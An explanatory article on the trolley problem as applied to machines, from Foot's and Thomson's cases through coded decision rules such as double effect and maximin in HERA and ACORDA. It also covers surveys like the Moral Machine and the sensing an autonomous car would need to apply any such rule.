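# The trolley problem as a test of machine ethics, and the sensing a robot would need to apply it

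## The trolley dilemma and why it was put to machines

The trolley problem is a family of thought experiments in moral philosophy about killing one person to save several. In the best-known case, a runaway trolley, or tram, is heading for five people, and someone can turn it onto a side track where it will kill one. Philosophers have argued over such cases since the late 1960s. From the mid-2000s, researchers also began applying them to machines, first driverless trains and later self-driving cars, to ask what moral rule a machine should follow when every action may hurt somebody. A person who hears the story is told how many people stand on each track and what will happen to them, but a car has to estimate those things from cameras and other sensors, and the estimates can be wrong.

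### The driver, the bystander and the footbridge

The trolley dilemma began as a side example in an argument about abortion. In *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, the English philosopher Philippa Foot (1967) wanted to test the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic writers relied on in that debate. The doctrine holds that causing harm as a foreseen side effect can be permissible even when it would be wrong to intend the same harm as an end or a means.

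She compared two cases. In one, the driver of a runaway tram can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track he enters will die. In the other case, rioters hold five hostages and demand a culprit, and a judge can save the five only by framing an innocent man and having him executed. Both cases weigh one life against five, yet people say without hesitation that the driver should steer towards the one man, while most are appalled at the idea of the judge framing an innocent man.

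The doctrine of double effect can explain the difference between the two cases. The driver foresees a death, but his plan does not depend on it, whereas the judge's plan requires his victim to die. Foot had once found the arguments for the doctrine conclusive, but by 1967 she preferred a different account. In this account, people have negative duties not to injure others and positive duties to bring aid, and the negative duties are generally stricter. The driver will injure somebody whichever way he steers, so he should do the least injury he can. The judge would be inflicting an injury in order to bring aid, which the reasoning about the driver does not justify.

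The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson named the problem in a 1976 paper, which also added a footbridge to the story, according to Jacobin's *Judith Jarvis Thomson (1929–2020)* (2020). Her later and clearer article, *The Trolley Problem* (Thomson, 1985), gives the choice to a bystander instead of the driver. The brakes have failed, the driver has fainted, and the bystander is standing at a switch that can send the trolley onto a spur with one workman on it. This case is a problem for Foot's account. A bystander who throws the switch kills one person, while a bystander who does nothing lets five die. If killing one is worse than letting five die, the bystander must not throw the switch, but Thomson thought the bystander may.

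In the footbridge case, you are standing on a bridge over the track next to a very heavy man. Only a heavy weight will stop the trolley before it reaches five workmen, and a little shove would put the man in its path. Everyone Thomson asked about this case said that you may not shove him.

The philosophical puzzle is that people judge these cases differently even though the number of deaths is the same in each. Under a rule based only on the number of deaths, the answer is the same for the driver, the bystander and the person on the bridge, so anyone who would throw the switch but not shove the man must be responding to something else. One candidate is whether saving the five depends on the victim being there. The bystander could save them even if the side track were empty, but the person on the bridge needs the heavy man's body to stop the trolley. Thomson thought this explanation too simple.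 She imagined a side track that loops back towards the five, so that only the lone workman's body stops the trolley from reaching them. The bystander now needs the workman to be there, but Thomson still thought it permissible to turn the trolley.

Thomson's own answer in 1985 appealed to rights. The bystander redirects an existing threat toward fewer people, and turning a trolley does not in itself infringe anyone's rights, whereas shoving a man off a bridge does, even if he lands unhurt. She admitted that it was not clear to her why morality should contain such an exemption, and she later stopped rejecting Foot's solution. *Thomson's Trolley Problem*, a reply to that change of mind, argues that she was mistaken to do so and that no solution is uncontroversial.

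### From trams to trains to cars

Machine ethics is the study of how to build moral decision-making into computers and robots. It deals with what the machines themselves do, unlike the older field of computer ethics, which is about how people use computers.

*Why Machine Ethics?* (Allen, Wallach and Smit, 2006), one of the early papers to put the trolley problem to machines, opens with a trolley approaching a fork, with five workers on one track and one on the other. It asks what the reader would do as the driver, and then what a computer or robot would do. Driverless trains were already common at airports and were starting to appear on the London Underground and on the metros of Paris and Copenhagen. Allen, Wallach and Smit thought that dilemmas like the trolley case would become more likely as rail networks grew more complex. The paper asks whether a driverless train should take account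 of who is on the tracks if it had information that one track held five workers and the other a child.

Allen and colleagues gave no answer. They called the trains of the day "ethically oblivious", and most of their article is about what it would take to build anything better. The question about the child combines an ethical question, whether a child's life should weigh differently from a worker's, with an engineering one, how a train would know that the figure on the track is a child. Introducing the child with "suppose" leaves out the engineering question. The article does state the requirement in general terms, saying that a system meant to minimise harm must be aware of the harmful consequences its actions could have.

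One of the three, Wallach, returned to the subject a few years later in *The Challenge of Moral Machines* (2009). He imagined a robot on the footbridge beside the large man and observed that it might find a solution people would rather not consider, such as throwing itself in front of the train. He also listed what a roboticist would want to know before any of this could work: what sensors and memory the robot would need, and how it would combine its information into an adequate picture of the situation.

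A train suits the dilemma because it runs on rails and has only two ways to go at a junction. A car can brake and can steer anywhere the road allows, so anyone moving the dilemma onto the road has to construct a situation that leaves the car only two options. The philosopher Jason Millar noted in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014) that by June 2014 major news outlets were already running stories about how a driverless car should behave in an unavoidable crash. In his own version, the tunnel problem, you are riding in an autonomous car on a single-lane road, approaching a narrow mountain tunnel. A child runs across, trips and lies in the middle of the lane. The car has "but two options": it can hit and kill the child, or it can swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you.

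Millar was more concerned with who gets to choose than with which option is right. He argued that, for the passenger, the choice is close to an end-of-life decision, which medicine leaves to the patient. A designer who fixes the answer for every buyer is therefore paternalistic, like a doctor who treats people without asking them. A reply on Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, adds that an override button would not solve the problem because there may be no time to react, so somebody has to decide beforehand, in the programming. LaCroix, otherwise a critic of the whole exercise, grants in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines* (2022) that a vehicle needs programming or training to make a decision in such a crash, however rare these crashes are.

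### Facts the decider gets for nothing

Nobody in these stories has to find anything out. The author simply grants the decider the following:

- There are two options. Thomson takes some trouble over this when she retells the driver's case: the brakes are dead and the valley sides are steep. Wallach's robot, by jumping, shows how easily a third option gets in.
- The decider knows the numbers. There are five and one, in plain view, and the bystander can take in the whole situation at a glance.
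- The deaths are certain. The lone workman cannot get off the track in time, and on the footbridge you happen to be an expert on trolleys who knows that a heavy weight will stop this one.
- The decider knows who the people are, whether workmen or a child. Thomson lets in a little doubt here. The five might be Mafia members in workmen's clothing who tied the one man to his track, in which case turning the trolley would be a bad mistake. She calls this a moral risk and moves on.
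- There is one moment of choice. The decider cannot slow down earlier, look again or change course halfway.

Foot acknowledged that a real driver could rarely be sure of killing the lone man, who might save himself by clinging to the tunnel wall. She deliberately set this uncertainty aside, which was sound because she was asking whether it matters in itself that a person intends a death. If the judge's victim were sure to die while the driver's had a chance of surviving, the comparison would mix up intention with likelihood. Wallach quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remark that in philosophers' thought experiments "the sun always shines, the batteries never go dead", but a robot has to work in conditions that are less than ideal.

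### Asking people and checking machines

When the dilemma turns up in research on machines, it may be doing either of two jobs.

Some researchers use the trolley dilemma to find out which rule people want a machine to follow. Robohub, a robotics news site, polled its readers on the tunnel problem. *My autonomous car, my safety* reports that 64% would have the car carry on and kill the child, 36% would have it swerve, and almost half found the choice easy. Robohub's readers are not a representative sample of the public, but the Moral Machine, an online survey, later used the same method on a much larger scale.

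Others use the dilemma to check what a machine does. *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020), a survey of implemented systems, found that simulated dilemmas were the most popular way to evaluate them, and predicted that this would continue because there was no other objective test. The prediction has held so far. *The Ethical Decision Head* (2026) proposes a component that would make a self-driving car's ethical choices, trains it on human feedback and evaluates it on 200 human-annotated collision scenarios. Its introduction claims that every junction where a collision is imminent is, in some form, a trolley problem. This is a strong claim, since the car may be unsure whether anyone is there. Researchers now use the dilemma to test language models too. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, put the trolley and footbridge cases to four OpenAI models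 and found that the answers shifted with the wording of the prompt.

Using the dilemma to survey people is easy to confuse with using it to test machines, because a test needs an answer key and a survey can supply one. LaCroix objects to using survey answers this way. If most respondents would spare the larger group, a researcher may score an algorithm as ethical for doing the same, although the score only measures agreement with the respondents. Neither use tests sensing. A survey respondent reads that a child is lying in the road, and a language model is given the number of workers in the prompt, so a good score is no evidence that a machine could have counted them.

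### Sense, predict, evaluate, act

On the road, a machine must work out the facts as well as choose what to do. At an ordinary crosswalk, according to LaCroix, the car has to detect that someone is waiting, recognise them as a pedestrian, predict whether they will step out, and respond by slowing or stopping. Detecting and recognising are both sensing, so adding a step to compare the possible responses gives a four-step sequence: sense, predict, evaluate, act. Engineers call the vehicle being analysed the ego vehicle.

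A self-driving car usually uses several kinds of sensors because each has weaknesses. Camera images are good for telling a person from a post but give distance only indirectly. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their return to produce a cloud of points with measured distances. Radar does something similar with radio waves and also measures how fast an object is approaching or receding. The software uses these signals to build a list of the objects around the car, with each one's position and motion.

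Prediction extends that list a few seconds into the future. Evaluation then estimates how each trajectory open to the car could affect the people nearby. A trajectory is a planned path with a speed at each point. A decision rule picks one of these trajectories. Here, a decision rule is any procedure that selects an action given a description of the situation and the available actions, such as "steer towards the smaller group" or "never swerve". Acting means sending the chosen trajectory to the steering and the brakes. The whole chain runs again a moment later on new data, so a real drive involves repeated decisions, unlike the single throw of a switch in the trolley dilemma.

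The evaluation step needs numbers that the trolley story never mentions. Collision probability is the chance that a given trajectory leads to contact with a given road user. Harm is the estimated severity of that person's injury if the collision happens, on a scale where 0 is no injury and 1 is death. Two definitions follow:

risk to a person = collision probability × harm

expected harm of an action = the sum of the risks to everyone the action affects

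In Foot's tram case, every collision probability is 1 and every harm is 1, so the expected harm on each track equals the number of people on it, 5 or 1. The choice can change when collisions are uncertain. In an invented example, each of the five has a 90% chance of hearing the tram and jumping clear, the man in the narrow tunnel has only a 20% chance of saving himself by clinging to the wall, and any collision is still fatal. Driving at the five then carries an expected harm of 5 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.5, and driving at the one carries 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. A rule that minimises expected harm would send the tram towards the five unless the chance of hitting each of them rose above 16%.

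## Moral rules written as procedures a machine can run

The rule "minimise expected harm", which sent the tram towards the five in the last example, is easy to program because it takes only a sum and a comparison. Most other moral rules require more information than a casualty count. They may depend on whether the machine would be killing somebody or only failing to save them, or on whether its plan would fail without the victim. For now, we assume that the machine has a correct description of the case, which lists the available actions, who dies under each, which action counts as doing nothing, and what causes what.

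### Five rules and three cases

Here are five decision rules, each short enough to program:

1. Minimise expected deaths. For each action, add up everyone's probability of dying, then take the action with the lowest total. This is the expected-harm rule with every collision fatal.
2. Never kill someone who would otherwise live. Strike out each action that kills a person who would survive if the machine acted differently. Letting somebody die by doing nothing does not count as killing. The machine may take any action that is left.
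3. Double effect. Strike out each action in which a death is the goal or a means to the goal, and each action whose harm outweighs its good.
4. Ordered duties. Keep the actions that comply with the first duty on a list, or keep them all if none complies. Then repeat with the second duty, and so on. The list used here has two duties: do not injure a human being, and do not let one come to harm through inaction.
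5. Maximin. For each action, find the person with the lowest chance of survival, then take the action under which that lowest chance is highest.

The table shows what they return for Foot's driver, Thomson's bystander at the switch and the person on the footbridge.

| Rule | Driver | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimise expected deaths | Steer at the one | Throw the switch | Shove the man |
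| Never kill someone who would otherwise live | No permitted action | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Double effect | Steer at the one | Tie (permits both) | Do nothing |
| Ordered duties | Tie | Do nothing | Do nothing |
| Maximin | Tie | Tie | Tie |

Double effect comes closest to the usual human answers, which are that the driver should steer toward the one person, the bystander may throw the switch, and nobody may push the man. Only the first rule picks a single action in all three cases, and it would produce a tie if the two groups were the same size.

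The second rule forbids every option the driver has. Because he is steering the tram, he kills someone whichever track he takes, and those victims would have lived if he had taken the other. This result depends on how the programmer describes the case. If staying on the current track counts as doing nothing, the rule permits the driver to continue into the five people and forbids him to turn. The programmer of a car has to decide whether holding a lane counts as doing nothing too. A moving car also keeps moving when the rule permits no action, so a rule like this needs a fallback.

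The duties in the fourth rule come from the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov, whose First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or to let one come to harm by doing nothing. Read as an absolute ban, the law rules out every option in all three cases, since somebody comes to harm either way. One way to avoid this is to rank the duties. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) describes a software agent with a ranked list of principles, such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property", that takes the least unethical action by that ranking. The agent can still choose when every option breaks some principle, but it relies on an outside source to label which actions break which principles.

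The order of the duties affects what the machine does. If the duty to prevent harm ranks first, the machine throws the switch, but it also pushes the man. The driver's two options tie under either order, because both injure someone and neither is inaction. If the machine counted victims instead of recording only whether it had broken a duty, it would steer toward the one person.

The philosopher Derek Leben proposed maximin for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The idea comes from the political philosopher John Rawls, who asked what self-interested people would agree to if they bargained from a fair starting position, without knowing who they would turn out to be. Rawls assumed they would guard against the worst outcome, since any of them might suffer it. Leben's algorithm takes the car's estimate of each person's chance of survival under each action and applies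 maximin to those numbers.

In the standard trolley cases, maximin ranks the options equally because somebody's chance of survival is zero whatever the machine does. A common way to break such a tie is to compare the second-worst-off person, then the third, and so on. At the switch, the survival chances from worst to best are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 if the bystander throws it and 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 if not. The second-worst-off person survives only if the bystander throws the switch, so the tie-break favours throwing it. The same comparison favours shoving the man off the footbridge, so maximin with this tie-break gives the same answers as minimising deaths in both cases.

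The two rules can give different answers when the chances of survival lie between 0 and 1. Under maximin, it is better to leave five people with a 50% chance of survival each than to leave one person with a 40% chance, although the first choice results in 2.5 expected deaths and the second in 0.6. Someone who cares about the total number of deaths will find this hard to accept, but a defender can reply that nobody should have to bear the worst risk just because the others outnumber them. *Against Leben's Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2017) argues against Leben's answer. Leben defends maximin at length in the book *Ethics for Robots* and extends the discussion to search and rescue drones.

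Philosophical Disquisitions (2017), a blog that discusses Leben's proposal, mentions two other candidate rules, heroic self-sacrifice, under which the car always sacrifices itself and its passenger, and a "Randian" rule that puts the driver's interests first. To apply either rule, the car would need information about who is inside it as well as who is outside.

### Testing whether a death is a means

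Double effect is harder to program than the other four rules because a list of who dies under each action does not show which deaths are means and which are side effects. A program must therefore test whether the harm is part of how the plan achieves its goal.

Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel (2017), in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, built such a test into HERA, a software library for robots that can judge the same action by several ethical principles. Somebody first has to write the situation down as a causal model. The model lists the possible actions and their consequences, gives each a whole-number utility, and states what the agent intends by each action. It also contains an equation for every consequence. For the switch case, the equations are:

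one dies := throw

five die := not throw

The sign := means that the left side is true exactly when the right side is. The death of the one person has utility −1 and the deaths of the five have utility −5, while their survival has utility +1 and +5, respectively. The bystander who throws the switch intends to save the five.

HERA's test for a means uses the idea of a but-for cause. One event is a but-for cause of another if both happen and the second would not have happened without the first. The software checks this by setting the first event to false, overriding that event's own equation, and working out everything downstream again. An action passes double effect if it meets all of these conditions:

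1. The act itself is not bad, so its own utility is at least 0.
2. The agent intends no bad consequence.
3. The agent intends at least one good consequence.
4. No bad consequence is a but-for cause of a good one.
5. The utilities of everything the act directly causes add up to more than 0.

Throwing the switch passes. To check the fourth condition, the software sets the workman to survive even though the bystander has thrown the switch. The five still live because the equation for their survival depends on the switch and not on him, so his death is a side effect. The utilities add up to −1 + 5 = 4, which meets the fifth condition. In the driver's case, steering toward the five fails that condition because the utilities add up to −5 + 1 = −4.

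Lindner and colleagues also tested a case without deaths. A care robot lies to the elderly Mr Smith, telling him that it will end up in the junkyard unless he exercises more. He believes it, exercises and becomes healthier. The false belief has utility −1 and his health +5, so the total is 4, the same as for the switch. HERA still forbids the lie, because the bad consequence is a means to the good one. If the software removes the false belief, Mr Smith does not exercise and his health does not improve.

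The footbridge is not among their examples, but it has the same causal shape as the lie, and the model is short:

man dies := shove

five die := not (man dies)

Assume that the deaths have the same utilities as before and that the person on the bridge intends only to save the five. Shoving itself has utility 0, so the first condition holds. The second and third hold because the only intended consequence is good, and the fifth holds because the sum is again 4. The fourth fails because the man's death is a but-for cause of the five's survival. If the man's survival is put into the model, the five die according to the second equation. HERA therefore forbids the shove.

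However, the man's death is not strictly what stops the trolley. His weight on the track does that, and it would work just as well if he somehow survived. A careful modeller might therefore write three equations:

man on track := shove

man dies := man on track

five die := not (man on track)

If the software now tests the case in which the man lives, he is still on the track and the five are still safe. His death is then a side effect, all five conditions hold, and HERA permits the shove. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness, one of the criticisms in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*. The modeller can restore the usual verdict by giving the man's presence in front of the trolley a negative utility of its own, but that means supplying the moral judgment the software was supposed to produce.

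The formula also has trouble with inaction. In HERA, refraining has no direct consequences, so the fifth condition has nothing to add up. Lindner and colleagues mark double effect as not applicable to refraining in their table of results, but they call refraining permissible when they discuss the switch case. The table of five rules above follows their discussion. If double effect did not apply to refraining, the formula would permit no action in the footbridge case, because the shove fails and refraining is not evaluated.

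HERA also includes a Pareto principle, which forbids an action only if some alternative is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. In the switch case it permits both actions, because each kills somebody who would live under the other. In *Perceived Difficulty of Moral Dilemmas Depends on Their Causal Structure*, Kuhnert, Lindner and colleagues (2017) predicted that people find dilemmas harder when the principle permits both actions. They compared cases like the switch with cases like an overloaded boat, where the crew can save three passengers by throwing the biggest person into the sea. That person will drown anyway if the boat sinks, so the principle permits only the throw. Participants' difficulty ratings supported the prediction that cases like the boat are easier.

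Lindner and colleagues think disagreement between principles is useful because a robot can then hesitate or ask a human. Their robot, IMMANUEL, gives its verdict aloud and explains which condition an action violates. That works for advice about lying to Mr Smith, but a car about to crash doesn't have time to consult a human.

In all of these examples, a person wrote the equations, utilities and intentions by hand. HERA can represent doubt, but only about values. In one example, the robot does not know whether people approve of baking cakes or of killing. Its belief that baking is permissible under the utilitarian principle starts at 50% and rises to 80% after it observes somebody praising a cake and somebody condemning a death. Lindner and colleagues left doubt about causes to future work. A car would have this kind of doubt if it could not tell whether swerving would hit anyone. *Moral Permissibility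 of Action Plans* (Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel, 2019) extended the approach from single actions to plans, which is closer to how a robot behaves.

### Double effect as a logic program

Pereira and Saptawijaya had programmed double effect differently some years earlier, in *Modelling Morality with Prospective Logic* (2009). A logic program consists of facts, such as "John is human" and "John is heavy", and if-then clauses that the software uses to derive what follows from them. Their system, ACORDA, treats each available decision as a hypothesis and derives its outcome. It discards decisions that end in an intentional killing, then chooses the remaining one with the fewest deaths. In the switch case, neither option involves an intentional killing, so the program throws the switch because fewer people die.

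In the footbridge case, the program derives that shoving John puts him on the track, that he stops the train because he is heavy, and that this kills one person, since John is human. Another clause labels any outcome in which a human stops the train as an intentional killing. The program therefore rejects the shove, and the only remaining option is to watch the five die. If there is also a heavy rock on the bridge, the program shoves the rock.

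HERA tests whether a death is a means by supposing that the death does not happen. In ACORDA, Pereira and Saptawijaya instead wrote the distinction into the clauses for each case. In the switch case, a clause directly labels the death on the side track as unintentional. In the footbridge case, the label depends on whether the thing that stops the train is human.

Pereira and Saptawijaya ran six trolley cases, and when they used double effect as the rule, the outputs matched the judgments most people give in psychological studies. But they chose double effect because it fits those judgments and then labelled the endings accordingly, so the runs mainly show that the code does what they intended.

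The looping side track, where only the workman's body stops the trolley, is a harder test because people disagree about the right answer. Most subjects in the studies said the bystander may not turn the trolley, but Thomson thought the bystander may. Pereira and Saptawijaya cite a claim that most moral philosophers agree with her. The philosopher Frances Kamm defends that view with a principle of triple effect, which distinguishes acting in order to bring about a harm from acting because a harm will occur. Under her principle, the bystander may turn the trolley because it will hit a man who is already there, but may not push a man onto an empty loop so that the trolley hits him.

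Pereira and Saptawijaya's program computes this difference from the actions needed to save the five. If the man is already on the loop, throwing the switch is enough. If the loop is empty, the program must add a second action, pushing the man onto it as an obstacle, and a clause classifies that outcome as an intentional killing. To switch from double to triple effect, they changed the definition of intentional killing and wrote a version of the loop case with outcomes to match. The program can apply either principle, but running it does not show which is preferable.

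The programmer supplies the facts in these programs, and the software treats anything it cannot derive as false, which is called the closed-world assumption. If the programmer leaves out the fact that John is on the side track, the program runs as if he were not there. Narayanan (2019), in *When is it right and good for an intelligent autonomous vehicle*, a paper on when a car should take over from its driver, objects that assuming full knowledge of the world causes trouble when knowledge is partial, vague or uncertain.

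The printed code for the switch case fits the story so closely that it fails if the side track is empty. Throwing the switch would then save five people without killing anyone, but the program has a clause for an ending in which one person on the side track dies and none for an ending in which nobody does. Because it requires every decision to reach a recognised ending, it would discard throwing the switch and let the five die. One extra clause would fix this, but somebody would have to notice that it was missing.

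### Forty-eight machines

HERA and ACORDA belong to a fairly small field. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) covers 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, found by searching eight library databases and following up related work. Both software and robots counted as machines, and a system could qualify without having been built if the paper described it in enough detail for someone to build it.

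Tolmeijer and colleagues sorted the machines by ethical theory. They started from the usual division into consequentialism, which judges actions by the well-being or utility they produce, deontology, which judges them by duties and rules, and virtue ethics, which is about good character. Minimising expected deaths is consequentialist, and a ban on killing is deontological. Double effect is partly deontological and partly consequentialist, since it bans certain means but also weighs harm against good.

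Sorting real systems by ethical theory was difficult. Two philosophers and a computer scientist assessed each system, and after several rounds they still could not agree on four papers, which they labelled "Ambiguous". They also sent a draft to 45 of the systems' authors. Of the 18 who replied, six agreed with the classification and twelve proposed changes or extra citations, most of them minor. Even a machine's designers may be unsure which theory it follows, so counts of machines per theory need some caution.

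Most researchers rely on simulated dilemmas for evaluation, according to the *Landscape* survey. Lindner and colleagues' three dilemmas and Pereira and Saptawijaya's six trolley cases are examples. Both groups wrote the cases, ran the rules on them and compared the answers with what they or other people thought right. This can expose a bad rule or a bug, but not an error in sensing.

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) cites the Tolmeijer survey's finding that implementations rarely address the effect of uncertainty. Narayanan similarly complains that earlier systems typically take fixed data as input instead of changing sensor readings. *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* (Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues, 2026) proposes a new architecture for ethical agents that is built around reasons and combines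 neural and symbolic methods.

Kolker and colleagues' program handles uncertainty by representing each action as a set of branches, one for each possible outcome, with a probability attached. It then checks whether the choice would still seem justified in hindsight at the end of each branch. In their introductory example, someone can take an apple or toss a coin for a holiday in Hawaii. A person who tosses and loses can still defend the choice, because the chance of a holiday was worth far more than an apple, whereas a person who took the apple passed up that chance. The program therefore recommends the coin toss. Somebody has to supply the branches, though Kolker and colleagues suggest that a planning algorithm could do this in future.

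## What people and machines do when given the dilemma

Pereira and Saptawijaya chose double effect for their program because it matches what most people say about trolleys. People might want something different from a car, because a car has passengers, somebody has to buy it, and the person judging it could one day be a pedestrian in its path. Researchers have therefore asked people about cars directly. They have also given similar dilemmas to language models and to small robots in a laboratory.

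### The car people approve of and the car they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, ran six online surveys between June and November 2015. They recruited US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and paid them 25 cents each. In the typical scenario, a driverless car is about to hit pedestrians and can save them only by sacrificing its passenger.

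In a survey of 182 people, 76% thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. They also rated how a car should be programmed, on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), and the median answer was 85. Only 67% expected real cars to work this way.

Another 451 participants saw versions with one to 100 pedestrians. When the car could save only one pedestrian, an average of 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger. Approval rose with the number of pedestrians, to about the level of the earlier survey. A rule that only minimises deaths gives no reason to choose between one passenger and one pedestrian, so an approval rate well below half suggests that people give some extra weight to the passenger, or perhaps to staying on course.

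Bonnefon and colleagues asked 259 people to imagine themselves in a car with another person, in some cases a family member. Even with a relative on board, participants rated sacrificing the passengers to reduce casualties above the midpoint of the morality scale. But when they rated how likely they would be to buy a car that would sacrifice them and their relative in this way, the median was only 19, compared with 50 for a car that would protect its passengers even if 10 or 20 pedestrians died.

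Another survey, of 267 people, found the same gap with a different method. Participants divided 100 points among several algorithms, including one that kills its own passenger to save ten people. That algorithm received a median of 50 points when they judged how moral it was, 50 when they judged what other people's cars should do, and 33 when they said what they would buy for themselves.

Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma, where everyone would be better off if all cooperated but each person gains by opting out. Regulation is the usual remedy, but the participants disliked that too. When 393 people considered a law requiring cars to minimise casualties, their median likelihood of buying such a car was 21, compared with 59 for a car without the regulation. Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that the law could cause more deaths than it prevents if it delays a safer technology.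 As an invented example, suppose driverless cars would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and the casualty-minimising setting would prevent another 10. If the law delayed the cars by a year, the setting would need 100 years to make up the loss.

It is hard to know whether buyers would behave like this. Respondents were rating a product they could not yet buy and considering a dilemma most of them would never face, and Bonnefon and colleagues warn that opinions at the start of a new public debate may not last. Mechanical Turk workers also may not represent the US population.

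Participants in the surveys knew exactly who would die under each option, so it is unclear whether people want a car to minimise expected deaths when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose a car can either kill its passenger for certain or carry on with a 10% chance of killing each of ten pedestrians. Both options have one expected death, but the 76% who would sacrifice a passenger to save ten people from certain death might not do so here. Bonnefon and colleagues acknowledge that their scenarios leave out this uncertainty, which later surveys on dividing risk cover more directly.

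### Forty million decisions

In June 2016, the same three researchers and several others launched the Moral Machine, a website that presents crash dilemmas as a kind of game. Each screen pictures two outcomes of an unavoidable accident, one if the car stays on course and one if it swerves, and the visitor clicks on the one they prefer. In one example, the car's brakes have failed. Staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills the car's passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

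The site drew far more people than a normal survey could. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, report 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories, covering nine choices:

- humans or pets
- more people or fewer
- the young or the elderly
- women or men
- the fit or the less fit
- people of higher or lower social status
- pedestrians crossing legally or jaywalkers
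- pedestrians or passengers
- staying on course or swerving

Each session has 13 dilemmas. One is entirely random, and the other 12 test the first six choices on the list, with two dilemmas for each. In every dilemma, the software also randomly varies the remaining three: whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, whether one of the groups is inside the car, and which group survives if the car does nothing. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor is very unlikely to see the same one twice.

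The random variation lets the researchers separate the effect of each attribute from the others, a method called conjoint analysis. For each attribute, they calculate the probability that visitors spare characters with it and subtract the probability that visitors spare characters with its opposite. For age, the difference is 0.49 in favour of the young. Since one of the two groups always survives, this means visitors spared the younger group in roughly three out of four of the dilemmas that set young against old.

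Visitors most strongly preferred to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the elderly. They also tended to spare women over men, athletes over overweight people, and executives over homeless people, but less strongly. Their preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers was weak.

The strength of these preferences varied by country. Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents by the similarity of their answers, which produced a Western, an Eastern and a Southern cluster. The preference for the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The Southern cluster, which is mostly Latin American, had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a strong one for sparing women. A manufacturer who wanted to follow public opinion would therefore need to decide whose opinion to follow,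 or sell cars that behave differently in different countries.

A sample of this size makes random error tiny, but it does not correct for self-selection among the visitors. Awad and colleagues say that policymakers should not treat the data as the final word on what societies want. They defend the data by pointing out that the country clusters match cultural groupings other researchers had already established, which would be unlikely if people had clicked at random.

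Awad and colleagues write that the experiment also treated both the type of each character, such as adult or child, and who would live or die as 100% certain. They call these assumptions "technologically unrealistic" but necessary to keep the project manageable. Visitors still had to look at a picture, and some relied on it without opening the written description, but recognising a cartoon boy on a screen is much easier than recognising a real boy partly hidden behind a parked van.

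### An option to treat everyone equally

A visitor to the Moral Machine must choose one group or the other, so someone who thinks a car should ignore gender cannot say so. Bigman and Gray (2020) argued in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that this forced choice produced the apparent preference for treating people unequally.

Researchers surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain about whom self-driving cars should save. Some participants had to choose, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. Others could also choose to treat the lives of both groups equally. Among those forced to choose between men and women, 87.7% would save the women. When the equal option was available, 97.9% took it. In a separate study of 993 people, 89.9% preferred a car whose decisions depend on features of the situation, such as how many lives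 are at stake, to one whose decisions also depend on people's age, gender and status.

In a reply printed with Bigman and Gray's article, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mention killing but "treat equally" does not, which makes the equal option sound better. One could describe the same policy as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In another study, they reworded the third option so that the car decides "who to save and who to kill" without considering personal features, and 92.6% still wanted it to ignore gender. But for half of the questions, support for equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points under the new wording.

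Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from sliders that visitors could set, one for each attribute, after finishing a session. The midpoint meant treating the two groups equally. The 585,531 people who moved at least one slider still favoured humans, larger groups, younger people and pedestrians who cross legally. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and social status, although visitors had tended to spare higher-status characters in the dilemmas. Each slider started at the site's estimate of the visitor's preference, which may have influenced where people left it, but the pattern was similar when Awad and colleagues counted only the sliders that people had moved.

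Under both methods, people favor saving more people over fewer. The results differ most on age, where about 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants chose equal treatment but most slider users did not. This difference also matters for engineering, because a car that must spare the young has to estimate people's ages. Bigman and Gray point out that a car can treat people equally by ignoring features such as age or failing to detect them, which is also closer to what cars can do. A legal ban on using personal features would have the same effect.

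### Blame for humans and for robots

The surveys so far asked what a car should do, but not whether people would hold a human driver to the same standard. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments that compared judgments of humans and robots. The 316 participants in total judged either a human or a robot that could sacrifice one person for the good of many.

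Participants expected the robot, more than the human, to sacrifice one person to save several. They also blamed the robot more than the human for not doing so. Most participants thought the sacrifice permissible for a human, but they blamed a human who made it more than one who did nothing.

If a robot at the switch follows the rule "never kill someone who would otherwise live", it does nothing. People blame a human less for doing nothing than for acting, but according to Malle and colleagues' results, they would blame a robot more than a human for the same inaction. A designer who wants a machine to copy human morality would have to decide whether it should behave as people do or as people want machines to behave.

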